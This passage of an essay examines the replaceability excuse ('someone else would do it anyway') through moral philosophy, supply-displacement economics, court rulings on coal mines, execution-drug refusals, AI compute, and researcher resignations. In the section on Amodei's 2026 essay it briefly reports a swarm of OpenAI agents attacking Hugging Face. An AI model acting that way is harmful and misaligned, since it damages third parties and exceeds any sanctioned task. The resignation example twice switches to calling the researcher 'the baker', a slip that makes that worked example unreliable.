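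Without a limit, this rule would also cover bystanders. The victim would have lived if the two gunmen and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here includes the two gunmen but not Astaire.

Another pair of Parfit's cases is closer to what people mean by saying the harm was coming anyway. X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Before it takes effect, Y kills him painlessly. If Y would have killed him with or without the poison, X and Y together harm him and both act wrongly. Suppose instead that Y kills him only because he is already dying, and that killing him is the only way to save someone else. Parfit says Y ought to do it, and X alone is the real murderer.

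So it matters what a person would have done if the other had held back. A developer that says "we published only because they had" claims to be like Y in the rescue. That is true only if the rival's program had already made the harm unavoidable, the developer was not planning to publish anyway, and its own program does enough good to make up for any further damage. A developer that had a release date before it heard of the rival is more like one of the gunmen.

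Parfit's own discussion of helping others shows a weakness in his rule. If a cart taking water to wounded men in a desert is already full, someone who arrives with another pint has no moral reason to pour it in, because the group of helpers is already large enough. But the pair of gunmen is also larger than necessary, since either could have stayed at home without saving the victim. It isn't clear why a gunman should be blamed for an unneeded shot if a helper gets no credit for unneeded water.

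Four years later, in an unfinished draft called *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) gave up the rule, writing, "I now believe that the mistake was mine". He still says that the gunmen together act wrongly. But if wrongness depends on what difference each act in fact made, he no longer says that each of them acts wrongly. Whether to blame them depends instead on what each had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each was attempting murder. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to shoot. If each knew that the other would fire, Parfit asks why each fired as well.

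### When each cites the other

Suppose A says it has to publish because B will, and B says the same about A. Each treats the other's choice as fixed, although the other is still making it.

In his draft, Parfit says that when A asks what A should do, B's act is "part of the circumstances", like the weather. When A and B ask what they should do together, neither act is part of the circumstances, because both are up to them. A can therefore use its prediction about B to choose its own act, but not to defend what they did together.

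The two excuses also can't both be sincere and correct, as long as each developer can see what the other does in time to respond. Suppose both are sincere, so that each developer would hold back if it saw the other hold back. Then A could have prevented the whole harm by holding back openly, and it was wrong to say that its choice made no difference. If B would instead have published whatever A did, then A predicted B correctly, but B was not telling the truth when it gave A as its reason.

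Both developers can be correct if they work in secret, because each then expects the other to publish and can't change that by quietly holding back. But Parfit argued in 1984 that a person who has done the best he can alone should also ask whether he belongs to a group that could do better, and whether he could persuade it to. On that view, A's fault might be failing to telephone B rather than publishing. Parfit also suggests a conditional promise, in which each person agrees to do his part if everyone else makes the same promise. This works only if people keep their promises, which is uncertain between rivals.

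In the draft he calls the developers' position a flat valley. If A holds back alone, nothing gets worse, and if B holds back too, both are better off. Holding back is therefore the right choice as long as it has no downside and there is any chance that B will do the same. It usually has some downside, so it matters how likely B is to hold back too.

### The small chance of making the difference

In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), Shelly Kagan uses such chances to answer the excuse without appealing to groups. Suppose a butcher orders chickens in crates of 25 and places a new order each time he has sold 25. Most customers who buy one chicken have no effect on how many the farm raises, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. Customers don't know which of them it will be, so each has a 1-in-25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer. On average, then, each purchase causes one more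 chicken to suffer.

In general, suppose that *n* people act, that one of their acts triggers a harm of size *B*, and that together the acts do some good *g*, shared equally among them. If each person is equally likely to be the one who triggers the harm, the expected value of one act is

(*g* − *B*) / *n*.

This is negative whenever the harm outweighs the good. "It probably won't be me" is true of every customer and excuses none of them.

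The same reasoning applies to the two developers, except that the uncertainty is about what B will do. If A thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that B will hold back too, then A saves an expected 20 accounts by holding back. But the chance that every rival holds back shrinks quickly with more rivals. If there are ten, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten do so is 1 in 1,024, and A's restraint saves about one account on average.

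Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that Kagan has no right to assume that the expected effect of one act equals the average effect. In his counterexample, Richard sells between 14,000 and 16,000 paper T-shirts a month. He always prints 20,000 and sells the rest to a neighbour who burns them. He will print 25,000 next month only if he sells more than 18,000 this month. Anyone who knows his sales can be almost certain that no purchase will trigger the increase, so the expected effect of buying one shirt is close to zero, not one extra shirt. Alastair Norcross, who has made the same argument as Kagan, replies that attacks of this kind fail. The dispute about real chickens depends on how supply chains work, but the T-shirt example does show that the existence of a trigger doesn't guarantee that the expected effect equals the average. A developer that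 hopes its restraint will change the outcome therefore needs some evidence about its rivals.

Budolfson also points out that if farmers deliberately raised so many surplus animals that no single purchase could matter, a consequentialist would have to say that buying their meat had become less objectionable, even though the farmers had become crueller. In the same way, replaceability gives each person a better excuse for doing something harmful when more people are willing to do it.

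A further problem arises when no single act triggers anything. Kagan describes a torture machine with 1,000 switches, each controlled by a different person and each with an effect too small for the victim to feel. He accepts that a simple appeal to chances fails here, but argues that some switch must make a difference the victim can feel. In a reply published the same year, Julia Nefsky denies that this follows. If she is right, each person's chance of making a felt difference could be zero. She also thinks the problem is deeper than whether an act is wrong, because if refraining changes nothing, we still have to explain what the point of it would be.

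### Complicity

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they act in order to do their share of it, even if their share makes no difference. One of his examples is the firebombing of Dresden in 1945. Any one crew could have stayed on the ground without noticeably changing what happened to the city, but each flew in order to do its part in destroying it. Kutz thinks this gives the survivors a complaint against every crew, including those whose bombs fell on streets that were already burning.

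This is much closer to how people talk about such cases than the arithmetic is. People would still blame the eleventh man in a gang beating even if ten had been enough. Budolfson similarly says that joining a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same. He is more doubtful about accounts that tie complicity to benefiting wrongdoers, because a purchase that doesn't change a firm's revenue doesn't benefit the firm. Kutz's account avoids this objection because it depends on what the participant intends to join in, whether or not anyone benefits.

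Kutz's account also distinguishes between people who make the same difference to the outcome. George's rival joins the laboratory to help it make weapons. If George joined to slow the work down, he would not share that aim, and the account gives some reason to judge him less harshly. The architects who refuse to design execution chambers can likewise say that they refused because they didn't want to take part in executions, not because they expected to prevent them.

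A consequentialist will reply that this explains why people resent participants, and perhaps why they should, but not why George should turn down a salary and let a worse man build the weapons. Kutz in effect answers Nefsky's worry by denying that the point of refusing must be to improve the outcome. This will not satisfy people who think improving the outcome is the only reason to do or avoid anything. Others think that what someone has done to his victims matters whether or not another person would have done it instead.

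### When refusing makes things worse

In George's case, someone else is certain to take his place and would do more harm. The consequentialist argument is most convincing in cases like this, as a change to the two developers' situation shows. Suppose there is room for only one program, and B will publish only if A doesn't. If A publishes, it will warn the bank a day early, and 1,000 customers will lose their savings. If B publishes, it will warn nobody, and 1,250 will lose theirs. If B is certain to step in, A's refusal means that 250 more customers lose their savings.

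If B is not certain to step in, A has to compare a certain loss of 1,000 accounts with a gamble. Let *p* be the chance that B holds back after A has refused. The expected loss from refusing is then 1,250 × (1 − *p*), which is less than 1,000 only if *p* is more than 20 per cent. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is 1,125 accounts. Parfit would say that A is now on a lower peak rather than in a flat valley. Both developers would do better by holding back together, but A makes things worse by holding back without B.

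The 250 people are hard to dismiss. Glover imagines Jim explaining that he has read an interesting article by Bernard Williams and must therefore keep his integrity, even though nineteen people will die. Glover compares him to an old woman in *The Brothers Karamazov* whose guardian angel is using an onion to pull her out of a lake of fire. When other sinners grab hold too, she kicks them away, shouting that it is her onion, and the onion breaks.

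But the argument needs both facts, and Williams stipulates them. In real life, George would have only the older chemist's word that the rival exists, is certain to accept and will work harder. Employers and colleagues have an obvious reason to say such things when they want someone to take a job, and an applicant who needs the money has an obvious motive for believing them. Both estimates could be wrong, and with the developers' numbers, refusing is as good as taking part if there is just a one-in-five chance that the replacement never arrives.

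### No effect, permitted, required

People often move from "someone else would do it" to "so I may do it", and sometimes to "so I should", as though these were the same claim, but each needs different support.

The claim that refusing has no effect is a prediction. It is true only if someone else immediately does all the work the refuser would have done, and the refusal has no side effects of the kind Glover lists. It is false in George's case, because his refusal speeds up the development of the weapons.

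The prediction that someone else would do it anyway justifies taking part only if acts are wrong solely because of the difference they make. Williams and Kutz reject that assumption, as did Parfit in 1984. Even people who accept it have to use the chances as they stood when the person decided, so a developer can't justify its decision by learning afterwards that its rival would have published. The fact that others are doing the same doesn't make taking part permissible either. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) observes, in its notes on Glover, that someone who cares about fairness may think it wrong not to do one's share even when this burdens nobody.

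It is much harder to show that someone is required to take part than that they are permitted to. The replacement must be worse, and likely enough to step in that this risk outweighs the chance that nobody does. The extra harm must also outweigh any reasons against participating. And taking part must be better than everything else the person could do, including refusing publicly, trying to persuade the rival and finding other work. If George's rival were no worse than George, he could at most claim that he was permitted to take part.

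Being replaceable is often a reason to leave. Parfit imagines a hundred miners trapped by rising water. It takes four people to raise the lift that saves them, and five are willing to help. One of the five could instead go elsewhere and, alone, save ten other people who would otherwise die. He should go, because the other four can save the miners without him. Similarly, if George's rival would do exactly the same work in the laboratory, George adds nothing by working there, and any useful job that only he would do is a better use of his skills as a chemist.

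## How much of what one supplier withholds do others replace?

In Williams's example, the laboratory has one post, and either George's rival takes it or nobody does. But most suppliers that refuse are withholding something that others also sell and could sell more of, such as oil or computing power. Those others usually replace part of what is withheld. The share they replace depends mainly on how sellers and buyers react when the price goes up.

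### A missing crate of strawberries

Suppose growers bring 100 crates of strawberries to a wholesale market each day, and one grower starts keeping a crate at home. The price rises a little, so other growers bring more and buyers take less, until the increase and the reduction add up to one crate.

Economists call the strength of such a response an elasticity. Let *s* be the percentage by which other growers increase their sales when the price rises by 1 per cent, and *e* the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. If the price rises by *x* per cent, the others bring about *sx* more crates and buyers take about *ex* fewer, so

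*sx* + *ex* = 1, which gives *x* = 1 / (*s* + *e*).

The others' share of the missing crate is the displacement, *d*, that the fireworks example simply assumed:

*d* = *s* / (*s* + *e*).

Total sales fall by the rest, which is *e* / (*s* + *e*) of the amount withheld. If *s* is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the price rises by two-thirds of 1 per cent, other growers replace two-thirds of the withheld crate, and total sales fall by a third of a crate.

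The refusal achieves almost nothing if *s* is much larger than *e*. That happens when many growers have spare fruit that costs no more to pick than what they already sell, or when buyers will pay almost anything, as a jam factory with orders to fill might. The refusal removes nearly the whole crate if nobody else can supply more, or if buyers readily switch to raspberries, though in that case it does good only if raspberries do less harm.

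The 80 per cent displacement for the fireworks shop means that other sellers respond to price four times as strongly as buyers do. The strict replaceability objection, in which *d* equals 1, holds only if other sellers will supply any amount at the old price or buyers ignore the price altogether.

Displacement also tends to grow with time. On the first morning, the other growers have already picked their fruit, so *s* is close to zero and the market sells almost a full crate less. By the next summer, they can have planted another row to replace more of the missing fruit.

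If a café instead stops buying its daily crate, the price falls, so growers bring less and other buyers take more. Total sales fall by *s* / (*s* + *e*) of a crate, or two-thirds with the same numbers. Refusing to buy therefore reduces total sales more than refusing to sell does when sellers respond to price more strongly than buyers, and less when they respond more weakly.

The formula applies to small changes in a competitive market, where no seller is big enough to set the price. It also assumes that the grower would otherwise have sold the crate, so keeping back fruit too bruised to sell doesn't count as withholding.

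### Oil that stays in the ground

Economists have studied displacement most thoroughly in fossil fuels, where they call it leakage. Nobody can observe it directly, because no record connects a well closed in New Mexico to the extra oil another company pumps as a result. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, therefore calculated it from published elasticities. They averaged 21 estimates for oil demand, which gave 0.33, and nine for oil supply, which gave 0.42. Dividing the supply elasticity by the sum of the two gives a displacement of 56 per cent.

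The averaged estimates vary a lot. Displacement ranges from 32 per cent, using the weakest supply response and the strongest demand response, to 82 per cent, using the strongest supply response and the weakest demand response.

Some oil also causes more emissions than other oil. A barrel from the Canadian oil sands causes about 650 kilograms of greenhouse gas emissions from well to exhaust pipe, and an average barrel about 520. If average oil replaces 57 per cent of a withheld oil-sands barrel, the saving is 650 − 0.57 × 520, or about 350 kilograms, a little over half of the 650 the refuser might claim. At this rate of displacement, withholding clean oil would increase emissions only if the replacement were more than about 1.75 times as dirty. Prest and colleagues ran 1.53 million simulations with different elasticities and types of oil, and emissions fell in nearly 99 per cent of them.

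*Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) models what would happen if Norway, which then produced about 2 per cent of the world's oil, produced less. In its main case, other producers replace 55 per cent of the withheld oil. Some users switch to coal and gas, which offsets another 9 per cent of the emissions cut, and differences in the energy needed for extraction offset a further 1 per cent. So for every tonne of carbon dioxide in the oil that Norway withholds, global emissions fall by 0.35 tonnes.

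That result depends heavily on OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries that includes Saudi Arabia. OPEC is large enough to set a price or a level of output, so its response is partly a decision and not just a reaction to the market.

| Assumption | Tonnes avoided per tonne Norway withholds |
|---|---|
| OPEC keeps the oil price fixed | 0.005 |
| Supply responds twice as strongly as demand | 0.20 |
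| Main case: OPEC maximizes its income | 0.35 |
| OPEC behaves like any competitive producer | 0.38 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 |
| Demand responds twice as strongly as supply | 0.53 |

If OPEC defends a fixed price, it has to replace every barrel Norway withholds, so the replaceability objection is correct. If OPEC instead keeps its output fixed, Norway's refusal prevents about half of the emissions. When one supplier is this large, a refuser learns more from finding out that supplier's plans than from a better estimate of the average elasticity.

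A refusal that others largely undo can still be the cheapest way to reduce a harm. Fæhn and colleagues find that Norway should make about two-thirds of any cut in global emissions by producing less oil, and only a third by using less at home, even though other suppliers undo more than half the benefit of producing less. They calculate that relying only on cuts in domestic use would more than double the cost. Some of Norway's ageing fields earn so little that closing them costs hardly anything.

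The economist Bård Harstad proposed a way to avoid displacement. Countries that want less oil burned could buy and leave unused the foreign deposits that would otherwise replace their own. Bargaining is difficult because an owner who knows why the buyer wants a deposit has a strong incentive to exaggerate how soon he planned to drill.

The most recent estimate comes from *Quantifying supply-side climate policies* (Ahlvik, Andersen and colleagues, 2026), which studied 84 reforms of oil production taxes between 2000 and 2019 by comparing the same companies' operations in different countries. When a tax rose by one percentage point, companies cut spending on exploration by 2.6 per cent, but conventional wells already in operation produced as much as before. The paper then modelled an extra 20-percentage-point tax in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the model, producers elsewhere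 replace 16 to 37 per cent of the lost oil in the first five years and 58 to 82 per cent by the end of the century, because by then they have had time to find and develop new fields. Over the whole period, they replace 47 to 73 per cent.

The lower figures come from assuming that buyers respond more strongly to price. Ahlvik and colleagues think their displacement estimates may be too high because they leave out the possibility that decades of expensive oil would lead people to develop better substitutes.

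Some supporters of production limits don't base their argument on other suppliers replacing little of what is withheld. In *On oil imports and climate leadership*, Erickson and Lazarus (2018) replied to critics, including California's governor, of their proposal that the state consider limiting its oil production. They mainly argued that limiting fossil fuel supply is an inevitable part of dealing with climate change. If every producer must eventually cut back, the fact that others would replace California's oil today is a reason to include them in the limits too, and a weaker reason for California to keep producing.

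### Two courts ask for evidence

Governments that approve coal mines have often argued that refusing would change nothing, because power stations and steelworks would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. The main US ruling on this argument is *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017), decided by the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Bureau had approved four leases in Wyoming containing about two billion tons of coal. The leases would extend the life of two mines that together produced almost a fifth of the country's coal. Burning the mines' yearly output would release about 382 million tons of carbon dioxide, roughly 6 per cent of US emissions in 2008.

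The Bureau had to compare issuing the coal leases with not issuing them. It concluded that emissions would be the same either way because other mines would make up the difference, and cited forecasts that the population and the demand for electricity would grow. But growth in demand is irrelevant to how buyers respond to a higher price, which determines how much of the withheld coal other mines replace. One of the forecasts the Bureau relied on included a scenario in which coal cost 52 per cent more in 2030 and Americans used 16 per cent less of it. The Bureau itself had written that the replacement coal would be "more costly", but it did not consider that people might then buy less.

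The judges held that nothing in the record supported the assumption of perfect substitution. They added that it would have been irrational even with more data, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand. Wyoming argued in court that the replacement coal would come from the same coalfield at the same low cost. This was a better argument, because cheap and plentiful coal nearby would make *s* very large, but the Bureau hadn't made it when it approved the leases.

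The victory had limited practical effect. The Tenth Circuit told the Bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in force, and companies were already mining under three of them. The judges didn't estimate displacement or require the Bureau to use a particular model. If the Bureau had produced evidence for 90 per cent displacement, it could presumably still have approved the mines. According to E&E News' *Feds on notice as court smacks down climate review for coal*, this was the first appeals court to rule directly on perfect substitution in coal leasing, although other courts had rejected similar reasoning about a coal railway in 2003 and a Colorado lease in 2014.

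Gloucester Resources wanted to mine coking coal, used in steelmaking, at Rocky Hill in New South Wales, Australia. The mine and its coal would have caused at least 37.8 million tonnes of emissions. An economist called by the company testified that if Australia didn't supply the coal, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. He also made the "they may do it worse" version of the objection, saying that emissions might even rise because Australian mines operate to higher standards.

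The NSW Land and Environment Court (2019) refused the Rocky Hill coal mine and rejected as unproven the argument that dirtier mines abroad would replace it. Experts on both sides had agreed that other Australian mines, already open or approved, could meet the demand, including demand for coal with Rocky Hill's particular properties, so production was unlikely to move abroad.

I think this is a good answer to the claim that emissions would rise, but a weaker one to the claim that they would stay the same, since coal from another mine also releases carbon dioxide. The court also reasoned that if a mine's emissions are unacceptable, it isn't rational to approve the mine on the grounds that someone else could cut emissions more cheaply. AUSPUBLAW's *Wrong place, wrong time* (2019), a legal commentary, attributes the judge's dismissal of the "market substitution" defence to his close review of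 the expert evidence. The ruling had some influence later that year, when a planning commission used similar reasoning on climate change to reject another large coal mine, at Bylong, according to Environmental Law Australia's *Gloucester Resources case*.

Neither court found that refusing a mine prevents all of its emissions, but both treated displacement as a factual claim and expected whoever relied on it to prove it. The same standard would be useful outside court, where people seldom ask an objector how much of the withheld supply others would replace.

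### Drug makers that would not supply executions

Other producers can replace withheld oil because there are so many of them. Drugs for executions came from only a few approved companies, so those companies could cut off the supply. Until 2009, most US states that carried out lethal injections used the same three drugs, beginning with an anaesthetic. The shortage started partly by accident in 2010, when the drug company Hospira stopped making the anaesthetic, thiopental, because of a production problem at one of its plants, according to Death Penalty News (2015). Prison Legal News' *Challenges, Secrecy Continue to Surround Use of Lethal Injection Drugs* reports that every supplier approved by the US Food and Drug Administration then restricted distribution, one after another, to keep its products out of executions.

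These companies kept selling the same drugs to hospitals, so they refused one kind of customer without reducing supply. Such a refusal works only if other customers don't resell the drugs to prisons. Scientific American describes a company that made its wholesalers sign an agreement not to sell to prisons for executions, and that promised to take back any misused stock for a refund. Several states had switched to the sedative midazolam. A major manufacturer refused to supply it to prisons or their middlemen, and at least six of the eight other manufacturers had policies against its use in executions, according to Live Science's *Death and Medicine*.

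The strawberry formula is little help here. A state with an execution scheduled needs only a few vials and won't cancel it if the price doubles, so *e* is close to zero. If the makers had cared only about price, others would have replaced every vial withheld. But the makers wouldn't sell at any price, so *s* was close to zero too, and the formula gives no useful answer when both are near zero. The outcome depended on whether a state could find one willing seller.

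Executions did become rarer. States carried out 35 in 2014, the fewest in two decades, according to WNYC's *Botched Lethal Injection Executions Reignite Death Penalty Debate* (2015). Scientific American's *Pfizer Ban on Lethal Drug Sales Complicates Executions in 20 States* counts only six states that carried out any in 2015. Drug makers' refusals don't explain the whole decline. Oklahoma had stopped executions because of legal battles, and Florida's were on hold after the Supreme Court struck down the way the state's judges imposed death sentences. But the shortage certainly constrained some states. The Marshall Project's *How the Drug Shortage Has Slowed the Death Penalty Treadmill* (2016) found that the drugs held by Virginia, Arizona and Arkansas were about to expire.

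Other states found ways around the refusals. Many turned to compounding pharmacies, small businesses that mix drugs to order and could make a version of the anaesthetic pentobarbital. *As execution drugs grow short, states scramble on capital punishment* (Zoroya, 2014) describes prison guards meeting in the desert to hand over chemicals, and a corrections official taking cash to a pharmacy in another state. *Behind the Curtain* (Konrad, 2018) lists methods including illegal imports, misrepresentation and new laws that kept suppliers' names secret. Some states also prepared to carry out executions without drugs. Tennessee allowed the electric chair as a fallback, Utah the firing squad and Oklahoma nitrogen gas.

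States tried new drug combinations and untested doses, and some of these substitutes were worse. WNYC reported that four executions in 2014 did not go well. In Arizona and Oklahoma, witnesses saw prisoners who had received midazolam twisting on the gurney for several minutes. A company that only wanted no part in killing anyone had largely succeeded, but someone who wanted fewer executions would have to weigh those that never happened against the extra suffering in some that did.

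### Models, computing power and chips

Like PredPol's software, an AI model isn't used up when customers use it, but every copy needs computers to run on. The formula therefore fits access to models and computing power better than it fits the invention of a new model.

Suppose a developer stops selling access to its chatbot, and five rivals sell one that is just as good. To replace it, the rivals only need to run more copies of their own models, so *s* depends on how much spare computing power they have, and displacement is likely to be high. It is higher still if one of the equivalent models is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run its trained parameters. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the publisher can't later withhold it from people who already have it.

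If nobody else has an equivalent model, rivals at first have nothing to copy and replace none of the withheld capability. They start to replace it once a second developer builds one, so what the refusal achieves depends largely on how long that takes.

Physical equipment is harder to replace. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only seller of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC, in Taiwan, makes most of the world's most advanced chips. If ASML refuses a customer, that customer has no other manufacturer to buy from, and developing an equivalent machine takes many years. In this respect ASML is in a stronger position than the drug makers, whose products small pharmacies could mix themselves. But a refused customer can still look for older machines, which need more steps to print the same pattern, or for a middleman willing to resell.

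Even a dominant chip designer has less power to limit supply by refusing than the company that manufactures its chips. Suppose a leading designer cancels an order for a million chips at TSMC. This frees production capacity that a rival designer may be waiting to use. The cancellation then mostly changes which designer's chips get made, whereas a refusal by TSMC reduces the number made. So even in an industry with few suppliers, a company has to control the stage that limits production for its refusal to reduce supply much.

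The same reasoning applies to a buyer who refuses, such as a developer that cancels a training run and gives up 100 rented computers. Companies can't build chip factories quickly, so in the short run the supply of computing hardly responds to price. If *s* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.5, the rental price falls until other customers take about 83 of the computers, and total use drops by only about 17. Some of those customers may be the developer's competitors.

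If the developer owns the 100 computers and leaves them switched off, it reduces supply and demand by the same amount, so the rental price should stay the same and total use falls by the full 100. Fæhn and colleagues derive the same result for a country that cuts its oil production and its oil consumption together. Leaving the computers idle is also much more expensive for the developer, which keeps paying for machines it doesn't use.

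These calculations leave out customers who would have used the new model and may now pay a rival to train one. Also, only a few companies train frontier models, and each can decide how to respond to a competitor's refusal, much as OPEC can when Norway withholds oil. The calculations instead treat these companies as many suppliers that simply react to prices.

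## Does it matter if one researcher walks away?

A researcher who resigns from an AI company because she thinks the work is dangerous may be told, like Williams's chemist George, that somebody else will do it. Her resignation may still slow the work, because the company has to find a replacement, who may be slower, start late or leave a gap where they worked before.

### What an empty desk costs

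The direct effect of leaving a job therefore has three parts. The company loses the leaver's work while the post is empty. After that, it loses the difference between her work and that of the next-best hire. The replacement also doesn't do the work he would otherwise have done.

Suppose a researcher runs 10 experiments a month that help make a model more capable. She would have stayed another two years, but she resigns and leaves AI research. The company takes four months to replace her, and her replacement runs eight experiments a month. Over the two years, the company gets 160 experiments instead of the 240 she would have run, so displacement is two-thirds. It loses 40 experiments while the job is vacant and another 40 because her replacement is slower.

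If the new man used to teach maths, AI research loses only those 80 experiments. If he ran seven experiments a month at a rival company, the rival loses up to 140 over his 20 months in the new job. The total loss is then up to 220, nearly as many as the baker would have run herself. The rival will presumably hire someone too, so the actual loss is somewhere between 80 and 220.

The replacement's priorities also matter. According to *replaceability with differing priorities*, a post on the EA Forum, taking a job that an equally suitable person would have filled may mostly advance that person's priorities, because they are now free to pursue them. Resigning does the reverse. If the baker's replacement would otherwise have studied AI safety at a university, her departure has probably worked against her own aims by moving a safety researcher into making models more capable.

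### How 80,000 Hours changed its mind

80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to do good, made replaceability one of its key early ideas. In its example, a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations really saves fewer than 100 lives, because someone else would probably have taken the job if she hadn't. The organisation sometimes went further and suggested that a worker's direct effect is typically near zero. It used this to partly defend taking harmful jobs, for instance to give the salary away.

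80,000 Hours withdrew that version in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015). The surgeon example shows that her effect is less than 100 lives, but not how much less, and half of a large harm is still a large harm. Employers sometimes can't find anybody else at the same salary. Many also find hiring difficult, so their second choice may be much worse than the person they hire. The effects on other employers are also hard to trace. The post adds a moral objection that Parfit would have recognised: it is wrong to shoot someone even if a hitman is about to do it.

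80,000 Hours apologised, partly because its earlier claims might have discouraged people from taking useful jobs, including jobs at 80,000 Hours. Its revised view relies on reasoning and on what employers say about hiring, not on measurements of what happens to jobs after people turn them down. 80,000 Hours concludes that the importance of replaceability is very uncertain and varies by job, and it recommends asking employers what they would do if they couldn't hire you. That is sensible, although an employer who is trying to recruit you may not give a neutral answer.

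The revision equally strengthens the arguments for leaving a harmful job and for staying in a useful one, because an employer loses more work when someone resigns if people are hard to replace. Safety researchers at AI companies disagree about whether their own jobs are harmful or useful.

### Rotblat and Hinton

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. He left after learning, near the end of 1944, that the Germans had given up. The project tested a bomb the following July, and the United States dropped two on Japan in August. Thousands of people worked at the project's Los Alamos laboratory, so losing one physicist probably did not delay the bomb.

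Rotblat had joined because he thought somebody else was going to build the bomb. When that turned out to be false, almost all of his colleagues stayed. In an essay he published forty years later, he recalled that many of them wanted to see whether the physics worked, others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some worried about their careers. This is one wartime project, but it suggests that people who cite a rival may have other reasons for carrying on, and may not stop when the rival is gone.

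His departure had little indirect effect at the time either, because he agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland. His case therefore shows little about what a public resignation could have done. He later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War, and he and the conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Leaving the project may have given him more authority as a campaigner, as Glover's argument about hypocrisy implies, but some physicists who stayed until the end also campaigned against nuclear weapons.

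Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped make modern AI possible, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." There is some evidence for this, since several researchers independently worked out versions of backpropagation, the method of training neural networks that Hinton helped make famous. But for long periods few people worked on neural networks, and a researcher is harder to replace in a small, unfashionable field, so somebody else might have needed several more years to do the same work.

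Hinton's excuse concerns decades of research, which he couldn't undo by resigning at 75. By then Google had plenty of other people who could build neural networks. His departure mattered mainly because reporters wanted to know why he had left and, unlike Rotblat, he was free to tell them.

### What followed Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said he was leaving the industry.

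Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested, though he still had shares in OpenAI. Giving up the Anthropic shares made it harder to dismiss his warning as marketing. Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners.

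A week later he gave two reasons for rejecting Anthropic's case for taking part, according to 凤凰网科技's *因“末日警告”走红 前研究员批评Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese account of a Business Insider report. He said nobody should join such a race even if it is inevitable, which is close to Williams's position. He also said Anthropic had done much to start the latest race, to build self-improving AI, because it believed the race was inevitable, and that OpenAI had dropped other products to keep up. If that is right, rivals' plans did depend on Anthropic's actions, and the replaceability objection fails at its third premise.

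The direct effect of his resignation was probably small, since he had been there only four months and Anthropic is well known enough to attract a replacement. But it drew far more attention than earlier resignations. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post (paddo, 2026), reports that the first message had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024, with a similar warning about safety, had reached 6 million, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) also describes a surge of public attention to AI risk.

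On the Saturday after Coxon's message, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on developers to slow the pace at which they improve their models. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI quickly agreed. All this happened in less than a week, but the timing alone does not show that one researcher changed the minds of three of the most powerful people in the industry.

The order of events is weak evidence for that. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* notes that in early June Anthropic had called for slowing or suspending development, and in late July Altman had said that developers might need to slow down voluntarily. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies, including Amodei, had also signed a petition for a slower pace. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he became convinced "over the last few months" because AI had begun to speed up its own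 development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. His essay also commits Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which a company would probably need more than four days to agree on.

Coxon and Amodei were also reacting to some of the same events. Coxon told Mills that recent cyber incidents had made the danger evident. If those incidents influenced both men, the resignation may not have caused the essay, even though it came first.

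The resignation may still have affected when Amodei published, how strongly he put his case and how quickly Altman and Musk answered. According to paddo, Amodei told CNN on the Sunday that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. But Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Without dated drafts showing how much of the essay Amodei had written before 8 September, nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have appeared that week anyway.

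There is better evidence that Coxon influenced other researchers. He prompted two of them to speak, though he didn't give them their opinions. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned and had planned to explain his decision at some point. He writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that Coxon's resignation made him want to say more now. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making models behave as intended), replied to Coxon in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Hubinger as saying that Coxon was correct, that he himself put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 per cent, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

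### Should safety-minded staff leave?

A month after Coxon resigned, Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, asked others to do the same. He addressed his open letter, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He argues that the companies' safety efforts are not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to keep doing work he loved.

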